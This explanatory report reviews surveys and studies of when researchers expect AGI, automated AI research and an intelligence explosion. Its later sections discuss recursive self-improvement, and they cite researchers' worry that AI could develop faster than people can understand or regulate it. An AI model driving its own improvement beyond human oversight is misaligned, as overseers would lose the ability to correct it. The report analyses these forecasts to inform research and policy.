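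The experts' 50% date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% of 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' answers for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the overall 50% date is about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation treats the median answers as though they came from one person, but it can be compared with the AI Impacts forecast.

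| Overall chance | HLMI, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | AGI, LEAP experts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2039 |
| 50% | 2047 | about 2057 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2100 |

At first sight, experts seem to have become more cautious since 2023. LEAP's milestone should also be easier to reach than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person. Its only clearly stricter requirement is that the system beat a very good professional in each occupation, whereas the HLMI question refers only to human workers.

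However, several differences between the surveys make LEAP's date later. The institute reports the median expert's forecast, while AI Impacts averages everyone's curves. In the 2023 data, the median respondent's 50% date was three to six years later than the average curve's, depending on the answer format, so this difference could account for about 30% to 60% of the ten-year gap. LEAP's experts also had to predict a majority vote. A system might meet the definition several years before most of the panel agreed that it had, especially because someone would have to test it in every non-physical occupation. AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

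LEAP's panel is also a different population, which includes economists and policy specialists. The effects of these differences can't be separated without asking both groups the same question, so LEAP's result is not evidence that AI researchers have gone back to expecting later dates.

The institute's post also gives two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes it as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the longer definition. Panelists probably used the longer definition, since the post introduces it as the wording of the question, but the two might produce different years.

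LEAP asked one question twice, in mid-2025 and spring 2026, though it was about AI's impact instead of AGI. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 as a "technology of the decade," electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

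Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Because the institute compared the same people, a change in the sample cannot explain these results, though it might explain those in the AI Impacts series.

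But the movement was small. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much. A higher expected impact by 2040 also doesn't necessarily mean an earlier AGI, although the institute's headline included the words "Update Their AI Timelines." A panelist might have come to think that existing kinds of AI would spread further through the economy.

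### Other groups and individual forecasters

Groups outside the research community often give earlier dates. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed people who work in national security. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would exist by 2040. In the 2023 AI Impacts forecast, HLMI does not reach a 90% chance until 2186.

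AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 from an open online survey for 2025. The survey asked when AI would be better than humans at every cognitive task. The project's organizers, who publish forecasts of advanced AI, called these timelines "fairly aggressive." Participants were about right on AI's 2025 benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth. Their accuracy on one year's scores shows some skill, but not that they know how far such scores are from human-level ability.

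The median dates from the open survey and from LEAP's experts are 20 years apart, even before adjusting for the 20% chance the experts give that their panel never agrees this century. Both surveys cover mainly cognitive work, and they were less than two years apart. Differences between groups can therefore exceed the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Comparing a survey of one group in 2023 with a survey of another in 2026 can show a large acceleration or none, depending on the groups.

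Repeated forecasts on the same question are more useful. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for general AI on Metaculus dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This drop came after the big shift in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that expectations of early AGI did not fade with the novelty of ChatGPT. However, Metaculus users change over time and are not a sample of researchers.

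Some forecasters publish revisions every few months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All." An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress that would follow if AI systems improved AI and each gain sped up the next. "After all" suggests that the project had moved away from 2027 before returning to it. Frequent updates show reversals that a survey every year or two can miss. But a few professional forecasters can change their minds without the rest of the field doing the same.

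Researchers' views on the desirable pace of AI may be shifting too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two results are not directly comparable, since wanting to stop development is a stronger position than feeling more optimistic about slower progress. Neither result can be converted into a timeline, since a researcher might want a slowdown because AGI seems close or because today's systems already do harm.

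University researchers are still more reluctant to speculate about the future, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account written after an October 2026 meeting on AI safety. But the academic finds it very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues would now confidently say AI won't manage soon. When asked, some colleagues say AI will surpass people at every cognitive task "soon enough," but they otherwise seem to live as before. One person's impression of colleagues is weak evidence, and "soon enough" could mean five years or 25. Asking conference authors the 2023 question again would show which they mean.

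## When researchers expect AI to write AI code and do AI research

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment website on its own by 2028 and of producing a publishable machine-learning paper by 2042. They expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable only after 2050. Later surveys have mostly covered smaller steps, such as software tasks that take a person a working day. The median expert expects AI to handle those tasks fairly reliably by 2030.

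### From a sorting program to a new study

| Milestone | Even chance, 2016 survey | Change in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 | Even chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | 2.5 years shorter | 2028 or earlier |
| Build a website that takes payments | – | – | 2028 or earlier |
| Fine-tune a language model | – | – | 2028 or earlier |
| Find and patch a security flaw | – | – | 2033 or earlier |
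| Replicate a machine-learning paper | – | – | 2035 |
| Run a new study and write the paper | – | – | 2042 |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on respondents' region | 21.8 years shorter | Between 2050 and 2116 |

Grace and colleagues added the five middle milestones in 2023, so only the first and last have earlier forecasts. The changes in the third column exclude extreme answers and come from the half of respondents who gave years for set probabilities.

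Some of the 2023 dates are ranges because the paper shows them only on a chart, which ranks the milestones by date. The Python task is the earliest of all 39 tasks. The security flaw task is the latest of the 33 that respondents expected within ten years. The job of AI researcher falls between solving a famous open problem in mathematics (2050) and full automation of labor (2116).

For the Python task, an AI system has to write efficient, readable code for a short program, such as one that sorts a list. Grace and colleagues received 36 answers about this task in 2016, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do it within 8.2 years. The forecast wait was shorter in 2023 than in 2022, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about eight months longer to almost six years shorter, so the difference could be random.

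The payment website is a much bigger job because the system has to build the pages customers see, the software behind them and a secure connection for payments, without further human input. To fine-tune a model, the system has to download an existing open-source language model and train it further until it scores better on a benchmark that someone else chose beforehand. This is the first milestone in the table at which AI improves another AI system, though the improvement can be tiny.

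Finding and patching a security flaw also starts from a one-sentence instruction, but the flaw must be in the code of a project with more than 100,000 users. Other people have probably already searched code that popular for flaws, which may be why respondents expected AI to manage this later than the website. The replication has to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results. The new study has to produce a paper good enough for a top conference to publish.

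The dates get later as success becomes harder to check. A program can test whether a list is in order or a benchmark score has risen, and developers can run such tests millions of times while training a system. Researchers replicating a paper have a published result to match, but they must judge whether a different number means the original was wrong or the new code has a bug. With a new study, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and expert reviewers often disagree about whether a paper deserves publication. Respondents did not explain their dates, so the difficulty of checking is only one possible explanation. It would fit the seven-year gap between replicating a paper and writing one, since the two tasks may involve similar amounts of programming.

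The task forecasts also depend on the survey's generous definition of "feasible." A task counts as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it, even if none has yet and however much the system would cost to run. A laboratory that spent a fortune on computing to produce one acceptable paper would arguably have reached the 2042 milestone.

### Replacing the AI researcher

The question about the job of AI researcher sets a higher standard, since machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts (2022) asked respondents in how many years "present-day occupations will be fully automatable," and listed truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

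The term "present-day" matters more for this job than for the other three. If AI takes over programming, researchers will spend their time on whatever is left, such as directing AI systems and checking their results. A respondent who imagined that future job might say it was far from automatable, even if machines could by then do nearly everything a researcher did in 2022. The question is about the 2022 job, but respondents may have answered about the future one.

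AI Impacts reported that respondents to its 2023 survey expected the job of AI researcher to be fully automated 25 years earlier than respondents in 2022 did. Among those who gave years for set probabilities, the trimmed average wait fell by 21.8 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 35.1. The addition of four publication venues in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the old and new venues gave dates about five months apart.

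AI researcher is also the only one of the four listed occupations that 2023 respondents expected to be automatable earlier than 2016 respondents did. AI Impacts reports the 2016 medians for both answer formats.

| Occupation | 2016: years until a 50% chance | 2016: chance within 50 years | Change in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% | Almost none |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% | 3.5 years shorter |
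| Surgeon | 30 | 50% | 5.9 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% | 21.8 years shorter |
| Respondent's own choice of a job among the last to be automated | 100 | 3.5% | 31.7 years shorter |

The contrast with 2016 arises partly because near-term forecasts, such as the one for truck drivers, could not move much earlier by 2023, while a forecast for the end of the century could move by decades.

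The kind of work probably matters too. AI researcher is the only one of the four jobs that a person can do entirely at a computer, and the most striking progress between the surveys was in systems that write text and code. However, greater optimism about research in general should also have shortened the forecasts for mathematics. The expected wait for AI that routinely proves theorems worthy of top journals was the same in 2022 and 2023, although the estimate could be off by seven years either way. Over the longer period, it fell from 43 years in 2016 to 22 in 2023.

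The 2016 forecast for AI researchers is an unreliable baseline. Only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labor that year, and the occupation questions belonged to the same set. Respondents who had studied in Europe gave an even chance that AI researchers' work could be automated within 80 years, compared with 109 years for those who had studied in Asia and 124 for those who had studied in North America. For the other three jobs, the Asian group gave the earliest dates. A few extreme answers could easily have produced this unusual order, since each regional group had at most a few dozen people. The shift since 2022 is better evidence that opinion changed, because those surveys had more respondents and used a consistent method.

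The 2016 answers also show how much this forecast depends on the answer format. The median respondent who named years gave AI researchers a 50% chance of being automatable within 50 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 10%. For truck drivers, both formats produced a 50% chance within ten years. The format seems to have a large influence on people's answers when they can't picture how a job would be automated, and little when they can.

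### Why the job comes so much later than its tasks

Most respondents were invited to the survey because they had recently run a study and written it up. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing the same by 2042, but they expected the job of AI researcher to last at least eight years after that, and perhaps many decades.

The simplest explanation is that the job also requires judgment about which questions to study and when to give up on an approach. This judgment is hard to train because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good. The standard for the job is also higher because it includes cost, which the standard for the task does not.

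These differences explain only part of the gap. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to include choosing research questions, and respondents gave it an even chance by 2047, only five years after their date for the research paper. Asking about an occupation therefore probably pushes the date for automating AI researchers later, as it seems to do for full automation of labor. People asked about their own profession may have thought of things that had gone wrong in their projects, including problems a machine would not have.

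Respondents may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. In 2016, the median respondent expected surgeons to be automatable 20 years before AI researchers. But surgery requires fine control of the hands and decisions that can kill a patient, and robots have progressed more slowly than software. AI researchers know their own work much better than surgery, so they may see the subtleties only in their own job. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

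In 2016, the median respondent expected 50 years to pass between the automation of AI researchers and that of the last occupations. There is a sensible argument for putting AI research closer to the end, because machines that could do it could presumably help to soon automate the remaining jobs.

More than half of the Anthropic staff surveyed by Sacher and colleagues expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030, so they show no such tendency to overrate their own work. Asking surgeons and AI researchers about both professions would show whether each group thinks its own is safer from automation.

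Missing answers could also have affected the forecast, because people who were asked to name years for when AI researchers' jobs would be automated skipped that question more often than any other. If they skipped it because they thought the job could never be automated, the published date is too early, but they may equally have found the question too vague.

Anyone could use the public 2023 dataset to partly explain the decades-long gap between the dates given for AI writing a paper and for AI replacing AI researchers. Each task question drew about 250 answers, and roughly 28% of respondents also answered the occupation questions. If the two assignments were independent, about 70 people gave both dates. If these people also put the job decades after the paper, they presumably believe the rest of a researcher's work is much harder to automate. If their two dates are close, the gap comes mainly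 from comparing different groups of people.

### Forecasts of software skill since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its LEAP panel about narrower skills that are easier to measure. One common measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In spring 2026, the institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

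On task length, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, which is unusual. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round of the panel, the two groups mostly agree, and when they don't, the experts tend to predict more progress. The superforecasters may have given more weight to the recent trend, as experienced forecasters often do, while the experts may have thought more about what could slow it down.

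An AI that does a day's work correctly four times out of five would change how software companies operate, but somebody would still have to find the one failure in five. It would also be far from replacing a researcher. Suppose a conference paper takes one person about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Going from eight hours to 500 means doubling the length of the task six times. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every year after 2030, AI would reach paper-sized projects in 2036. If it doubled every two years, AI would reach them in 2042, which matches the AI Impacts forecast only because of the numbers chosen for this example. Research also differs from a very long programming task because the researcher may discover halfway through that the goal was wrong.

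In an earlier round, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

The miss looks smaller when counted in individual problems. A reader who commented on the institute's report noted that the subset used contained only 15 problems and that the four leading models had each solved one. The experts' forecasts therefore amounted to about two problems in 2026 and five by 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a few lucky solutions can look like years of progress. The four earlier models had together solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

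The panel was also divided. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. The median gives a poor idea of what the more optimistic panelists expected, and their forecasts proved more accurate.

In the same round of LEAP, the median expert gave an even chance that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The public's date was a year earlier and the superforecasters' a year later. A software company that small would probably need AI to do most of its programming. But investors might also pay that much for a good idea, or for a company that hires contractors instead of employees, so the forecast is only weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

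The panelists' hiring forecasts are even harder to interpret, because the share of beginners among new hires would not change if AI replaced junior and senior programmers at the same rate. At the time of the survey, people with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panelists thought AI would take over work that beginners used to do, while others blamed the economy.

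### From assistant to autonomous developer

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities about the automation of AI research. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI systems would get better at coding and mathematics first and at AI development later, and would gradually change from assistants into autonomous developers. They agreed much less about how long this would take.

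On this view, AI replaces AI researchers gradually. A person first asks the system for a few lines of code, later hands it a whole experiment, and eventually reads only the results. The AI Impacts milestones roughly follow this path, from a sorting program to a complete study, but the question about the occupation of AI researcher covers only the end of it. Two researchers who expect the same gradual change could answer that question with dates decades apart if one of them thinks people will keep a small but essential role for a long time.

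Twenty-five people are too few to represent the profession, and the interviewers chose researchers with something to say about the subject. The interviews are more useful for showing what researchers mean by automation than for estimating how many hold each view. They also suggest a better survey question, in which respondents could estimate what share of an AI project's working hours people will still supply in 2030 or 2035. The answers would produce a curve instead of one distant date.

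### What laboratory staff say about their own work

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, they said they already used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to it, so by their own account Claude was still mainly an assistant.

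The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up a project, because programmers also spend time deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and looking for mistakes. If programming takes up half of a project and AI makes it four times faster, the project still needs 62.5% of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

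Staff may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. The best evidence comes from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one.

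Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and in machine learning had both predicted reductions of nearly 40%.

The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Its participants used tools from early 2025 and knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant had less to add. The finding about self-assessment will probably hold for longer, because people can save effort without saving time, and waiting for an AI to finish may feel shorter than typing the same code.

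A task that would have taken METR's programmers 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80, about two-thirds of the real time. The 50% productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported also means doing the same work in two-thirds of the time. If they misjudged their speed as badly as METR's programmers did, their real gain was about zero.

Much larger reported gains would still be gains after this correction. Most of the Anthropic staff in the later study by Sacher and colleagues reported finishing a task in a quarter of the time or less. If they made the same error, a task they thought took a quarter of the time would really have taken about 37% of it, which is still nearly three times as fast. But their answers may describe the tasks on which AI helped most, and nobody has measured whether the error stays the same size as the tools improve.

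METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design no longer worked well. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that AI made no difference. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks, so the real gains may well have been larger than the experiment showed.

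## What researchers expect once AI does AI research

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey saw about an even chance that the main argument for an *intelligence explosion* is broadly correct. Respondents who were asked how likely a dramatic speedup was within a fixed time put the chance at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 80% within thirty.

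### The feedback argument

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely they thought it was that this argument is "broadly correct": If AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
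| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in all three years, but only just. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose one of the two lower ranges and 29% chose one of the two higher ones. Only 299 people answered, so the 47% could be off by about six percentage points from sampling error, and the true median might be "unlikely." Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range gives an average of about 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023.

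Respondents who give the argument an even chance of being correct may still think an explosion is less likely than that. The argument starts from the assumption that AI already does nearly all research and development, which they may not expect for decades. Its conclusion is also only that progress "could" become ten times faster, so a researcher who thinks an explosion is possible but improbable might well call the argument correct.

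### Two and thirty years after HLMI

Two further questions ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to give probabilities within two years and within thirty years of that point. Neither question uses the word "could."

| Outcome | Median for two years | Median for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
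| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. This is a fair reading, because the thirty-year answers are compatible with very gradual change. If the pace of technology rises tenfold over thirty years, it grows by about 8% a year. To rise tenfold in two years, it would have to more than triple each year, which the median respondent thought unlikely.

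A 20% chance is still high for something so disruptive. Multiplied by the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, it suggests roughly a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by then and technological progress speeds up tenfold within two years of its arrival. This assumes that respondents would give the same 20% whether HLMI came early or late.

The two-year answers are hard to interpret because an explosion might start before HLMI arrives. HLMI includes physical work, which AI research hardly needs. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development first, and technology to speed up as a result, could reasonably doubt that a further tenfold increase would follow HLMI. They would then give the same low answer as someone who doubts that an explosion will happen at all.

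Many respondents may have overlooked that the second question counts machines as "vastly better" if they are vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a system would cost about an eightieth as much after two years. Physical jobs also need robots, whose hardware may not get cheaper nearly so fast, but a median answer of 10% suggests that respondents were thinking mainly about ability.

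AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of the three questions, so the medians come from different people and don't show that any one respondent thinks a tenfold speedup is more likely than vastly superhuman machines. That view would make sense, though, because millions of AI researchers only as good as human ones could still speed up technology enormously.

These views barely changed over seven years. AI Impacts reports the same medians for 2016 and 2022, except that the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%. All four medians were the same in 2023 as in 2022, even though the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier between those two surveys. Researchers apparently changed their minds about when HLMI would come but not about what would follow. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 20% or 80% while opinion shifts somewhat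 around it.

### A pilot survey with conditions

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on what would follow if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. The participants were eight experts, chosen for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. Only five of the experts had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research.

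The organizers measured AI progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would require progress to be three times as fast.

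The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The deadline is demanding because the last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. A participant who expected a threefold acceleration in 2030 would have had to give a low probability.

Participants then answered again under several assumptions about what AI could do. One assumption was that AI would score highly on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day. This hardly changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One wrote that novelty and open-ended planning matter more for speeding up research, and that the benchmark does not capture them.

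Supposing that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month had more effect, raising the superforecasters' median from 8% to 18% but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between the medians does shrink from 12 points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rises. A forecaster who answered 8% and 18% could think AI had at most a 44% chance of managing such projects in time, because 18% of any higher chance would exceed 8%. An expert who answered 20% and 20.5% would have to think success at month-long projects was either almost certain already or nearly irrelevant to acceleration.

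The experts' forecast rose above 50% only when they had to assume that a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical even then. The experts therefore seem to see a large difference between AI finishing a month's project and AI replacing the person who would have done it. Conference authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey similarly expected AI to produce its first publishable paper years before it automated their job.

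The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year. Experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, while superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extreme effects.

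A later and much larger survey found no such gap, though its question was about importance instead of upheaval. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, and superforecasters gave 31.5%.

With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so replacing one person could change it considerably. METR calls its results suggestive and notes that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. In describing a later survey about AI use, METR (2026) warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, and the pilot's question about a threefold change in the growth of effective compute was very complex. The pilot doesn't give a reliable estimate of how likely AI researchers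 in general think an acceleration is. It is most useful for finding out which evidence would change people's minds, and even a few careful participants can be enough for that.

### Laboratories and universities

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed in 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk by making AI more capable in general. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six raised the danger that whoever automated research first would gain a lead nobody else could close.

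Sixteen of the 25 researchers also expressed doubts, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 both named the risk and expressed such doubts. They may have thought an explosion unlikely but serious enough to worry about, or feared the effects of a more modest acceleration. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers all said they regularly discussed the subject with colleagues and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that a person who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

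The interviewees offered competing explanations for this divide. Some company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in the field and to companies' need to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide even if working there changed nobody's mind.

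The divide was only partial. At least four of the nine academics interviewed named automated AI research as a top risk, since only five of all the interviewees did not. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while one company researcher expected the change to be gradual. Chan and colleagues' paper, which argues that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic and many from universities.

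A professor from China told the interviewers that people there do not believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies care mainly about applications. This is one person's impression. It is compatible with the AI Impacts finding that researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others do, because a person can expect HLMI early and still doubt that it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

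Concern may be less common across the profession than among the 25 people Field and colleagues questioned, 20 of whom expressed it. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They had found many of those 25 through papers on self-improving AI, personal recommendations and contacts from a training program in AI safety. They also asked about intelligence explosions before they asked about risks. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question that suggested no topic, only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

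Some of the counts are also uncertain. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 people thought companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use or for governments, but according to its results, half of the 20 people with a clear answer thought so. If companies do this, academics and the public would be slow to notice an acceleration, and surveys of conference authors would be slow to reflect it.

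### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

The case for an explosion rests on how easily software can be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If AI became as good as expert researchers and took no more computing power to run than it does today, one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues think the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

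Diminishing returns are the opposing force, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further advance takes more work. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the two forces in a simple economic model. They find that AI software has probably been improving faster than the effort needed to improve it has grown, which favors acceleration. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two works are not independent.

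The model in the later paper describes the quality of AI software, *A*, and the amount of research labor, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

A higher *λ* means that extra labor helps more, and a higher *β* means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Once AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more labor, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*.

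Using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Chan and colleagues set *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If *λ* were 0.8 instead, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before.

The data do not rule out the slower case. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range for the ratio of *λ* to *β* extends below 1. Computing power also grew quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The formula cannot hold for long in any case, because it implies that software would become infinitely good after about 19 months.

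### Computing power and experiments

The model leaves out computing power, which came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and 20 million automated researchers would share the same chips. Participants in the METR pilot thought a rapid acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert expects the power capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year, although newer chips do more computation per watt.

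How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are informative. If researchers can test an idea on a tiny model and predict how it will work on a huge one, they can run many tests on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question. The largest training runs also slow research, because they can take three months or more.

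Even explosive progress in AI software might not make technology in general advance ten times faster, as described in the AI Impacts questions, because new drugs need trials and new materials need factories. A researcher could expect AI to improve itself very quickly and still give a 20% chance of that tenfold speedup within the first two years.

### Whether AI can tell a good idea from a bad one

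Fifteen of the researchers in the 2025 interviews distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought judging ideas was the hard part, since AI can already produce any number of them. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to recognize the valuable ones.

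A researcher at a leading company described the same ability as a threshold, saying that once a model can reliably rank its own answers, it no longer needs a person to check them, and human time stops limiting progress.

Opinion on this point may be changing. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reported that all its participants expected automation over the next five years to focus on tasks such as coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Chan and colleagues cite later work in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

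*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools. For an intelligence explosion, it matters greatly whether AI automates all of the research or only most of it. If people still had to choose the research questions, and this took a tenth of the time a project takes now, research could go at most ten times as fast as it does today, however quickly AI did the rest.

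## Scoring the forecasts against what has happened

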